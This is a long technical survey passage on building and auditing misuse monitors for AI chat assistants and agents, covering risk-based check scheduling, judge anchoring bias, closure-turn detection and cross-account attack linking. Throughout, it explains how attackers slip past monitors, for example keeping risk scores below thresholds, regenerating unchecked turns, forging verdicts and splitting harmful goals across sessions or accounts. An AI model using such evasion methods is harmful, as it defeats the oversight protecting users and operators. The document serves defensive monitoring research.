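*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested risk-based scheduling on an AI agent that handles loans, payments and other financial tasks. Before each tool call, the FinHarness system uses fixed rules to score the risk of the user's request and the proposed action. If the scores of the last five steps add up to more than 1.0, GPT-4o judges the step. Otherwise, the smaller GPT-4o mini does. Five steps that each score 0.22 add up to 1.10, so a series of weak signals can trigger a check by GPT-4o.

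The researchers ran the system on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved | Calls to the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% | 0 |
| FinHarness, choosing the judge by risk | 15.0% | 39.3% | 138 |
| FinHarness, stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% | 646 |

Scheduling full re-evaluations by risk cut calls to the stronger judge by a factor of 4.7, but let through 16 attacks instead of 9. This reduction is in calls rather than tokens, so the saving in money could be larger or smaller.

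FinHarness called the stronger judge on 19.8% of steps in attacks and 20.3% of steps in legitimate cases. It therefore checked attack steps no more often than a random 20% draw would have, although it may have picked the riskier steps within each case. Jia and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew the rules. Such an attacker could keep every score at 0.2 or below, so the five-step total would never exceed 1.0.

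FinHarness is also more cautious than a monitor that skips turns, because the smaller model judges every step that the stronger one doesn't. But each judge receives only the current step and at most two earlier ones, so even the stronger judge doesn't perform a full analysis of the history.

The experiments more clearly support checking before an action. When GPT-4o judged every step using the previous five as context, 17.8% of attacks succeeded if it checked before the tool call and 38.3% if it checked afterwards. With FinHarness, 15.0% and 19.6% succeeded. But in both setups, checking first lowered the approval rate for legitimate cases by about seven percentage points.

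A conversation monitor could also run full analyses more often when its risk scores hover around the threshold, not only when they are high. *D²-Monitor*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, uses a similar trigger for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. It runs a small probe on every text and calls a larger one when the small probe's readings repeatedly fall close to its decision boundary. The number of these borderline readings predicted when the small probe would fail.

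### A combined schedule

No single schedule covers the weaknesses of the others, so the monitor should combine them:

1. At every turn, run a full analysis with a probability of at least 20%.
2. If seven turns in a row have passed without a scheduled analysis, run one on the eighth.
3. Raise the probability as risk rises, for example to 50% for a suspicious turn and 100% for one close to the alarm threshold.
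4. Before a high-stakes reply or action, always run a full analysis and hold the output until it finishes.

The table shows what the first two rules add for the 50-turn chat, assuming every analysis works. The last column is for an attacker who starts right after an analysis.

| Schedule | Average tokens | Four-turn stretch escapes | Ten-turn stretch escapes | Four-turn stretch escapes if the attacker sees the last analysis |
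|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth turn, secret start | 102,000 | 20% | Never | Always |
| Independent 20% checks | 102,000 | 41% | 11% | 41% |
| Independent 20% checks, at the latest every eighth turn | 122,000 | 29% | Never | 41% |

The limit uses about 20% more tokens and guarantees at least one analysis in every eight consecutive turns. Attackers who need fewer turns still can't be sure exactly when an analysis will run, because other checks happen at random.

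*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a similar design for small devices that check their own software. Malware that knows a fixed schedule can leave before each check and return afterwards, so the paper suggests secret random intervals with upper and lower bounds, and a timer that the malware can't read. It also allows an extra check on request around critical events such as software updates. A conversation monitor should copy the upper bound but not the lower one, because a minimum interval would give the attacker a safe period after each analysis.

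The 20% minimum protects against attacks that produce low risk scores. If the operator lowered it to 10% for turns that look safe, a low-scoring attack of four turns would escape 66% of the time, ignoring the eight-turn limit. At 50%, it would escape 6% of the time. The higher rate should also fade slowly, so that an attacker can't cancel it with one harmless question. In FinHarness, weak warning signs from the user's messages lose 30% of their weight with each new message, while serious ones, such as an invented approval code, keep their full weight for the rest of the session.

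The mandatory check matters most for attacks that need only one or two turns. For an agent, the operator can list actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. For an ordinary chat, the operator can use a low-compute classifier, of the kind used in cascades, to detect dangerous subjects. The classifier has to cover both the user's message and the draft reply.

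Suppose five turns of the 50-turn chat are high-stakes and spread evenly. Analyzing them adds about 51,000 tokens. If a tenth of the turns also look suspicious enough for the 50% rate, that adds about 15,000. The whole schedule uses at most about 190,000 tokens, or 37% of what a full analysis at every turn would use.

Some details of the software can undo these protections:

- The monitor should make a new random draw for every reply, including regenerated ones. If the draw depends only on the turn number, an attacker who finds an unchecked turn can regenerate it as often as they like.
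- The count towards the eight-turn limit should include regenerated replies and carry over when the user opens a new conversation. Otherwise, a series of three-turn conversations would never reach the limit.
- A triggered or mandatory analysis shouldn't reset that count. Otherwise, an attacker could ask a harmless high-stakes question to postpone the next scheduled analysis.

### Budgets and users who force expensive checks

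Triggers let users influence how much work the monitor does. A user who sets one off at every turn of a 50-turn chat makes the monitor read 510,000 tokens instead of about 190,000. They may want to run up the operator's bill, or to overload the monitor so that it drops analyses of another account. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes more generally that an optimisation whose running time depends on the input can leak information and let attackers slow the system down.

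In Carpent and colleagues' setting, a device that runs checks on request first has to verify who is asking, because each check takes a lot of computation. A device that sets its own schedule doesn't need to. A conversation monitor can't verify what triggers its checks in the same way, because the user writes the triggering text. But a user can increase the number of random checks only by sending more messages, which the operator can limit.

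The operator should therefore reserve computing capacity for the random and mandatory analyses, so that a flood of triggers can't use it up. The operator should also limit how much triggered work each account can cause per hour. When an account reaches the limit, the monitor should slow replies to that account instead of skipping analyses, because skipping them would reward an attacker for reaching the limit. Slower replies will annoy some legitimate users, such as chemists whose ordinary questions often trigger a check, and the operator can give them a higher limit after a review.

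During a busy period, the monitor can postpone a random analysis by a turn or two, as long as it still runs before the eight-turn limit. Carpent and colleagues describe a similar rule for devices busy with urgent work, but they also warn that malware could abort a check to avoid detection. A user should not be able to stop a running analysis by canceling a request or closing the chat window.

It is better to budget full re-evaluations for the whole service than for each conversation. If each turn has an independent 20% chance of a full re-evaluation, about 42% of 50-turn conversations would need more than ten, so a quota of ten would often leave the last turns unprotected. Across 10,000 turns, the monitor would run about 2,000 re-evaluations with a standard deviation of only 40, so the total is easy to plan for.

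Checking less often late in a long conversation saves tokens, because each analysis reads more text by then, but it also makes an attack easier to miss. Halving the rate of independent checks to 10% after turn 25 would cut average token use for the 50-turn chat from 102,000 to 64,000. It would also raise the escape rate for a four-turn stretch in the second half of the conversation from 41% to 66%, and that is when a patient attacker is most likely to ask for the harmful material.

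## What a full re-evaluation should read, and what to do when it finds something

Suppose the monitor runs a scheduled check at turn 30 of the boat conversation. To save tokens, the software gives the classifier the "safe" verdict from turn 3, a summary of turns 4 to 29 and the newest message. If the verdict was wrong or the summary left something out, the classifier will probably repeat the mistake. The check isn't really a full analysis, because most of what the classifier reads is the monitor's own earlier output.

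### Leaving out old verdicts and summaries

Language models tend to agree with a verdict they have been shown. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this on 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had got 222 of the cases wrong, judged against human labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when the prompt left out the classifier's label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. If a monitor ran five independent checks at these rates, at least one would correct the error 70% of the time without the classifier's label and 45% of the time with it.

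A false label can also make a model change a correct judgment. On the other 219 cases, the researchers presented a false label as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of them.

Leaving earlier verdicts out is simpler than telling the model to disregard them, which didn't help reliably. That instruction removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 cases, but on the 222 errors the old label still cut corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. In a separate test, where GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the instruction didn't help at all.

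Attackers can also forge verdicts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), testers wrote fake classifier outputs and approvals into their conversations, and the monitor caught 82% of these sessions. If a classifier never receives real verdicts in its prompt, the operator can instruct it to treat any text that looks like a verdict as suspicious.

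Summaries are risky because they can drop the detail that matters. For example, the summary "The user asked how to store varnish remover" leaves out how much there was and whether the garage was closed. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, automatic summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from a model paying too little attention to something in a long text. A better classifier might fix the attention problem, but it can't recover text that the summary left out.

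Those summaries were for AI agents, not monitors. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two guard models on conversations summarised by a small language model. With the summaries, Qwen3Guard missed 81.5% of attacks, compared with 78.8% with the conversations themselves, and blocked more harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 missed at least 99% of attacks either way.

The full analysis should therefore read the original messages and replies, all attachments and tool results, and the refused and deleted turns from the permanent log. It can still use a key-value cache, which saves computation without carrying over an earlier verdict.

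### How harmless text changes a verdict

Reading everything can also cause errors, because harmless material can change how a classifier judges the harmful part. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate of changed verdicts, at 24%.

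When the guardrails judged replies instead of requests, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse.

With harmless requests, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but most of these changes were corrections. Both results suggest that encyclopedic text makes a "safe" verdict more likely, which reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss more harmful requests.

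One passage was enough to cause most of the changes in the guardrails' verdicts, and adding more made little difference, so length is probably not the main cause. More reasoning lowered the rate of changes by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the one model where the researchers could measure it. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages also reduced the changes, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on requests were for the worse.

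A monitor has to read attachments because they may contain the harmful material. The operator can label each part of the input clearly, but should also measure how often the classifier's verdict changes when harmless documents surround a known attack.

### Whole transcripts, windows and cold readings

A full re-evaluation should read the whole transcript by default. A 50-turn chat of 20,000 tokens fits easily in current models' context windows, and no other method lets the classifier connect turn 5 with turn 45. But a classifier given the whole transcript may not use it well, as Hu and colleagues found with Llama 3.3.

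Some operators will want to split the transcript into windows to keep each reading short. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested a very short window on recordings of AI agents at work. In a typical violation, an agent read confidential data and then emailed it outside the company. Claude Haiku judged each step either in isolation or with the three most recent actions included.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe tasks |
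|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, three-step window | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running record of data and tools used | 94.7% | 11.8% |

In a test with only 38 violations and 34 safe tasks, the window added two detections and three false alarms, too few to show whether it helped or hurt. The result does suggest that a three-step window fixes little. Tasks averaged eight steps, so the window could easily leave out the step in which the agent read the confidential file.

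The running record in the last row looks far better. It stores the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. However, the monitor also receives the task type, which may explain most of the result. Across all 357 recordings, 90% of data-handling and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4% of system administration and debugging tasks. Flagging every data-handling and communication task would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe tasks. Similar rules produced most of the labels, without checking what the emails contained.

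A study cited in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives better evidence for keeping a structured record. In the study, attackers spread harmful code over several changes to a program. The share of these gradual attacks that went undetected fell from 93% to 47% when a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes was added. This monitor did much better than monitors that were only given more history.

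Longer, overlapping windows lose less, but because the classifier reads many turns twice, they make sense mainly for one that can't read long texts.

A third option is to have a classifier score only the latest reply, without the conversation that led to it. This is sometimes called a cold evaluation, or "cold eval". An attacker may spend 20 turns building a story in which a dangerous answer seems reasonable, but the story can't influence a classifier that doesn't receive it as input. The monitor can also compare the cold score with the score in context and treat a growing gap as a warning.

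I found no published test of this exact method, but two studies support it indirectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their classifiers tended to rate the same harmful reply as less harmful when the input included more of the preceding conversation. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) reports a similar effect for safety instructions in an agent's own prompt. With those instructions in place, 23.8% of single-request attacks and 44.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8.

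Cold readings have serious weaknesses. A reply such as "yes, about twice as much" can't be judged without the question. Fragmented and disguised replies, which got past Cunningham and colleagues' reply-only classifier, would get past a cold reading too. Legitimate work in chemistry or security will also look alarming out of context.

| Reading | Main advantage | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | Can connect any two turns | Harmless text and a persuasive story can pull the verdict towards "safe" |
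| Overlapping windows | Suits classifiers with short reading limits | Misses evidence spread over more turns than a window holds |
| Latest reply alone | Ignores the story around it | Misses fragments and disguised replies, and flags more legitimate specialists |

The monitor should base its verdict on the whole transcript and add a cold reading as a second opinion. If only the cold reading raises an alarm, a stronger classifier or a person should review the conversation before the monitor blocks anything.

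### Finding the turn that completes the harm

A correct verdict is of limited use if the user already has the harmful answer. Shen and colleagues therefore try to find the "closure turn", the first turn at which delivering the assistant's reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. It depends on the replies as well as the questions, since a vague answer to an alarming question may give the user nothing useful.

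In one of their examples, a user asks how to secure cryptocurrency transactions, then how websites validate them, and finally how to imitate that validation on a fake website. The third reply would complete the harm. A monitor that read only the user's messages blocked the conversation at the second turn, while two other monitors never blocked it.

The researchers' own monitor, TurnGate, reads the history, the new message and the draft reply, then passes or blocks the reply before the user sees it. To train it, they built a dataset called MTID:

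1. An automated attacker pursued each harmful goal through many different lines of questioning, adapting to the assistant's replies.
2. After each reply, a language model judged whether the conversation now contained enough to achieve the goal. The first turn that did became the closure turn.
3. A second model checked that turn. The researchers also verified that the conversation was still insufficient one turn earlier.
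4. The researchers generated harmless conversations on similar subjects, which have no closure turn.

With 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting points in chemistry and cybersecurity, and 20 conversations from each, MTID contains 16,000 conversations.

TurnGate is based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and was trained first on the labelled turns and then with rewards. Training rewarded it for passing replies before the closure turn and for blocking at that turn. It was penalised for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation, or blocking an attack too early. The penalty for blocking too early could shrink as the block came closer to the closure turn.

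| Monitor | Blocked at the closure turn | Blocked earlier | Missed | Harmless conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| TurnGate before the reward stage | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| Same model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, full history and draft reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |

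TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, though about half of those blocks came too early. It also blocked one in six harmless conversations. Those conversations were deliberately hard cases, so the rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, but a chemistry teacher might be blocked about as often.

The monitors in the two GPT-5.2 rows had different instructions as well as different inputs, so reading the replies may not be why one did worse. The monitor that read only user messages had to judge whether the requests, taken together, looked malicious. The one that also read the replies had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content, which is a poor test for an attack spread over several turns.

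Xu's results also show that accuracy can depend heavily on what a model is told to check. Xu asked language models to detect when an assistant had leaked another customer's data, including obvious cases such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average accuracy on those obvious cases from 58.9% to 83.8%. The full analysis should therefore include an explicit instruction to check whether the draft reply, added to everything the user already has, would complete something harmful.

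TurnGate was less reliable outside its training conditions. It missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, and 41.2% of chemistry attacks when trained only on cybersecurity. Against a live attacker who adapted to its blocks, 26% of attacks succeeded after one round of five attempts, and nearly 68% after five rounds. The closure turns are estimates, because how much information an attacker needs depends on what they already know.

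Even so, the closure turn is a useful target because it shows when checking a reply after delivery is too late. *THRD* (2026) describes a system that judges each reply after the user has received it and uses the result on the next turn. Its developers argue that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes a violation. That may be true early in an attack, but once the reply at the closure turn has been delivered, the monitor can only limit further harm, for example by refusing follow-up questions.

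Holding every reply until it is complete makes the service feel slow. Checking the text as it arrives may reduce the delay. Of the unsafe replies it detected, the monitor in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That figure excludes the unsafe replies it missed, and the last ingredient of a multi-turn attack could come in the final sentence, so the monitor should still hold high-stakes replies until they are complete.

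### Responding to a late finding

Suppose the full analysis at turn 30 finds that the boat conversation turned harmful some time ago. Every verdict since turn 3 is now in doubt, and so is any decision that relied on one. The operator should take these steps in order:

1. **Hold the current reply.** If the assistant is an agent, also pause its tools, since an action already under way may be harder to undo than a message.
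2. **Discard the stored state.** This includes the verdict, the summary, the reference point and any cached "passed" marks for text in the conversation. Keep a locked copy for investigators. Rebuild the cumulative score from the original turns instead of resetting it to zero.
3. **Re-read the skipped turns.** Find the closure turn and work out what the user received from then on.
4. **Review similar conversations.** Start with the same user's other chats, then look for similar replies to other users that the same version of the change test skipped.

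For the third step, the operator can use binary search instead of analyzing every turn, because a user who has enough information at one turn still has it at every later turn. With 27 possible turns, from 4 to 30, the first analysis covers the conversation up to turn 17 and shows which half contains the closure turn. Five analyses are enough to find it if the classifier makes no mistakes. Because it may make some, a person should read the turns on either side of the result.

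The operator can also see how late the monitor was from the gap between the closure turn and the alarm. If the change test skipped the closure turn, the conversation belongs in the set of attacks used to tune the test.

A monitor can have options besides passing and blocking. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that can also choose "caution". In one example, the user moves from general cybersecurity to how malware avoids detection. The system detects the narrowing focus but judges that the assistant could still answer helpfully in general terms. Caution suits an uncertain finding, but the monitor should block a reply when it clearly finds that the reply would complete the harm.

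Operators also need a way to handle false alarms. When harmful conversations are rare, most flagged users may be innocent, as with Hu and colleagues' detector. Shen and colleagues recommend an appeal process and checks on how the monitor performs for different groups of users.

The person who hears the appeal should read the transcript before seeing the monitor's verdict, because people also drift towards a number or judgment they have just seen. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimates were 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

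If the appeal succeeds, the operator should restore the user's access and correct the record. The decision covers only the turns the reviewer read, so it shouldn't exempt the rest of the conversation from monitoring.

### Attackers who use several conversations or accounts

An attacker can avoid all of this by spreading the work over several conversations, so no single transcript contains enough to cause the harm. Brown and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers targeted 30 victims by giving Claude Code small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

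The researchers built a system in which one AI agent splits a hacking exercise into ordinary engineering tasks and gives them to other agents, which don't know the goal. A standard monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

Their defence looks for related requests across all users:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request and its context into a vector and matches it to a group of similar ones, or starts a new group.
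3. Each group keeps its most suspicious examples, with duplicates removed.
4. When a request scores high, or moderate evidence builds up in a group, a language model reads the related examples together and decides whether they form one attack.

The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly refused about 2–3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations refused. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 15,000 of them, so a match between accounts should trigger a review rather than an automatic block.

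Six testers with full knowledge of the system attacked successive versions for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter related requests across several groups. The developers responded by comparing each request with several nearby groups. The system also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same attempt. It flagged harmful requests more often as related evidence built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

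Slow attackers are a problem here too. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies attackers who use many accounts to copy a model by collecting its answers. When these attackers gradually increased their activity during the weeks when the monitor was learning what was normal, every detector became much less effective, and two became almost useless. According to the same study, a customer testing a model from ten accounts looks just like an attacker.

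Keeping a risk record for each user is simpler and exposes less of other people's text, but it fails if the attacker keeps opening new accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. Those checks would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking for advice about an abusive partner.

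Linking conversations reduces users' privacy even when none of them is an attacker, because the monitor has to keep their information for longer and may show part of one person's conversation to a classifier that is judging someone else. Shen and colleagues call for rules on retention, access and consent. An operator could store vectors and scores for most conversations and keep extracts only from suspicious ones, with a fixed deletion date. Vectors can still reveal what a conversation was about, so they need protection too. Staff should have to record a reason before opening the text.

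Some services encrypt conversations so that even the operator can't read them. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail that can check encrypted prompts, but leaves reasoning over encrypted conversation histories to future work. Operators who use this encryption therefore can't yet rely on this kind of guardrail to detect gradual escalation.

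## Testing a monitor that skips turns

A monitor that skips turns may miss an attack because it skipped a turn, or because its full analysis would have missed the attack anyway. An operator can tell which by replaying the same recorded conversations, first with reuse off, so that a full analysis runs at every turn, and then with reuse on.

### One set of transcripts, two settings

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by what it reads, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes the score. The runs should differ only in what reuse itself changes, so the operator has to hold everything else fixed:

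1. Freeze the classifier, policy, alarm threshold and change test, and record their versions.
2. Label each attack with the turn where it starts and with its closure turn, the first at which the assistant's reply would complete the harm. The classifier under test shouldn't supply these labels.
3. Replay the transcripts one turn at a time with reuse off. Do this twice, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text.
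4. Replay them with reuse on, starting with no stored state and keeping the original pauses between turns.
5. Compare the results transcript by transcript.

An attack counts as detected only if the alarm comes before the reply at the closure turn reaches the user.

### What to measure

In this table, a harmful turn is one at which the correct verdict on the conversation so far would be to flag it.

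| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of turns skipped | Skipped turns divided by all turns |
| Share of harmful turns skipped | Skipped harmful turns divided by all harmful turns |
| Recall | Attacks detected in time divided by all attacks |
| False alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged at least once divided by all harmless conversations |
| Detection delay | Turns from the start of the attack to the alarm |
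| Longest gap | Most turns in a row without a full analysis |
| Cost | Price of everything the monitor reads and writes, including the change test |

The denominators matter because cache researchers use different ones. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) divides wrong reused answers by all requests, while *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) divides outdated reused answers by reused answers only. Suppose a monitor skips 8,000 of 10,000 turns, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. Its error rate looks low, at 0.4% of all turns or 0.5% of skipped turns, even though it skipped 80% of the harmful turns.

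Average detection delay can mislead too. Schirmer and colleagues average it over only the unsafe conversations that the monitor caught, leaving out the ones it missed. If a monitor catches 80 fast attacks after 2 turns and 80 slow ones after 12, its average delay is 7 turns. If skipping then makes it miss every slow attack, the average falls to 2, which looks like an improvement. The operator should compare delays only for attacks detected both with and without skipping, and separately list those missed because of skipping. Brown and colleagues also count the harmful turns that occur before detection, which is a closer measure of the damage done.

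Recall means little without the false alarm rate. The monitor that Pratap and colleagues audited flagged successful jailbreaks slightly less often than other conversations.

Pramod and colleagues calculate a monitor's cost by multiplying the tokens it reads by the input price, then adding the tokens it writes multiplied by the output price and the number of samples per score. The operator should keep the key-value cache on in both runs so that savings from the cache aren't attributed to skipping.

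### A worked audit

Suppose the operator replays 200 attack transcripts. The monitor detects 160 with reuse off and 130 with reuse on.

| | Detected with reuse on | Missed with reuse on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected with reuse off | 126 | 34 | 160 |
| Missed with reuse off | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Recall fell from 80% to 65% when the monitor skipped turns. The 36 attacks missed both with and without skipping show weaknesses in the classifier, which changing the skipping rules won't fix. The 34 attacks missed only with skipping are the ones to investigate for problems with reuse.

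If reuse made no difference, the 38 transcripts with different results should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 34 to 4 would then happen by chance less than once in a million audits. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in recall is about 9 to 21 percentage points. Using the same transcripts for both settings narrows this interval, which would have been about 6 to 24 points with a separate set of 200 attacks for each setting.

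The four gained detections are probably not a benefit of reuse. If the classifier always gave the same verdict on the same text, and nothing else could raise an alarm, running fewer analyses could lose detections but not add any. The gains therefore come from randomness in the classifier or from the stored state. The second run with reuse off helps separate these two causes. If the two runs with reuse off also differ by about four transcripts in each direction, chance explains the gains and probably about four of the losses.

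For each loss, the operator should look at the turns between the alarm in the run with reuse off and the closure turn.

| What happened on those turns with reuse on | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No full analysis ran | Change test | Force a full analysis there and check that it flags the conversation |
| A full analysis ran but found nothing | Stored state | Repeat it on the original text with the stored state cleared |
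| A full analysis flagged the conversation after the reply had gone out | Timing | Compare the times of the alarm and the reply |

Suppose this traces 19 losses to the change test, 7 to the stored state and 4 to timing, while the other 4 disappear on a rerun. The operator should start with the change test. If the logged distances show that its signals barely moved, the test needs a better signal or a lower threshold. The distances may instead show that the software overwrote the reference point on skipped turns, which is a bug.

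The operator then needs the same comparison on harmless conversations. Suppose the monitor flags 30 of 1,000 with reuse off and 18 with reuse on. The number drops because the monitor runs fewer analyses, not because it is more accurate. For a fair comparison, the operator can raise the alarm threshold in the run with reuse off until the monitor also flags 18. If the monitor still detects 150 attacks at that threshold, reuse loses 20 detections at the same false alarm rate.

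### What zero misses can prove

A monitor that misses nothing in a small test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 100 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so zero misses in 100 trials rules out only miss rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.3%, the operator needs about 1,000 trials without a miss.

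The limit applies separately to each kind of attack. If the 100 trials cover five kinds equally, zero misses in the 20 trials of any one kind is still consistent with a miss rate of about 14% for that kind. Transcripts generated from the same template also provide less evidence than the same number of independent transcripts, because a monitor that catches one will probably catch the rest.

A small set of safe conversations has the same problem. One of Schirmer and colleagues' methods for setting an alarm threshold adds 1/(*n* + 1) to a slightly reduced false alarm rate, where *n* is the number of safe conversations. An operator who wants at most 1% false alarms therefore needs at least 99 safe conversations, even if the monitor flags none of them. The operator has to set the threshold on different transcripts from those in the final test.

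### Choosing the transcripts

A test set should include attacks that finish within three turns and attacks that develop gradually over dozens. The test set from Hu and colleagues has conversations of 2 to 102 messages, with a median of 8. It covers slow escalation, single harmful messages in otherwise harmless conversations, and harmless discussions that turn towards harm only in the final message. The latter two are useful for evaluating a change test because the conversation gives no earlier warning.

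Hu and colleagues also removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation in full, in its first or last user message, or in two or more consecutive messages at the start or end. An operator should likewise remove test conversations that match those used to tune the change test. Mixing sources also helps. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) draws on three collections, including MTID, whose labelled closure turns are useful for testing timing.

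Few public collections are likely to cover edits and pauses, so the operator should create these cases from ordinary transcripts:

- **Edited histories.** Change, remove or reorder earlier turns, alone and in combination, and check that each edit forces a full analysis. Even one failure is a bug.
- **Long pauses.** Resume a conversation just before and just after each stored record expires, after a restart, and after a policy change. The monitor should never treat an old conversation as a new one.
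- **Changed sources.** Let an agent return to a web page after a day. Mansoor and colleagues estimate that half of the pages behind financial and news questions change within 15 hours, which implies that about two-thirds change within 24. A language model judged that only about a third of the changes they checked affected the answer, but a monitor can't know which ones matter without reading them.

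Harmless test conversations should become more detailed gradually, as real ones do. To create training data for its detector, *TRACE* started with 600 sensitive questions that an assistant should answer and put up to three turns before each one, leading gradually towards it. Conversations like these suit a paired test because they build up as attacks do but should end with a "safe" verdict. For example, a chemistry student's questions about solvents may cause the change test to trigger many full analyses, but the monitor shouldn't raise the alarm.

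The set also needs real conversations. The 183 conversations that made GradSafe look so accurate in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* were written by a model. Most were two turns long, and they covered subjects such as cooking and travel. Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem. A threshold set for their weighted sum of signals on one dataset flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample from another. After they reset the thresholds on their own benchmark, their neural network still flagged 11.6% to 20.0% of about 1,000 real chats, depending on the benchmark version.

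### What two published tests found

*CivicShield*, the design for government chatbots, appeared in March 2026 with a simulated test of four of its seven layers on 1,436 scenarios. The simulated system caught all 30 slow-drift attacks, which ran 18 to 25 turns, on average at turn 11.7, or 57% of the way through. It also caught all 40 Crescendo attacks, on average at turn 4.8 of 11.6.

With only 30 slow attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 89% to 100%. The system's developer also wrote those attacks, which may have made them easier to detect. In the same test, the system caught 47.0% of harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, but 70.0% of similar requests written by the developer. On HarmBench, another public benchmark, it caught 71.2%, compared with 76.7% of the developer's similar requests.

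The system raised its slow-drift alarms once enough security-related vocabulary had appeared. On JailbreakBench, it caught all ten requests about malware and hacking but only two of ten about harassment and discrimination. A slow attack involving a subject with less distinctive vocabulary might therefore go unnoticed longer.

The reported false alarm rate of 2.9% covers 720 harmless cases, most of them single messages. Every false alarm came from the 150 multi-turn conversations, where the rate was 14.0%. That is the relevant figure for a conversation monitor, and even it may be too low, because the developer used the same 150 conversations to define normal behaviour for one of the layers. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) notes that CivicShield has been evaluated only in simulation. CivicShield also scores every turn, so its results don't show the effect of skipping turns.

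The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues, released in October 2026, tests timing more strictly. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some attacks, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking tasks. In others, a tool result contains malicious instructions. The benchmark also includes harmless controls and runs in which the agent refuses.

Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside the window. The table shows results for split-up tasks with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless runs. Each column uses the best threshold for its measure.

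| What the monitor judges | Harmful runs flagged at any time | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotes picked out by a first model call | 93.2% | 49.5% |

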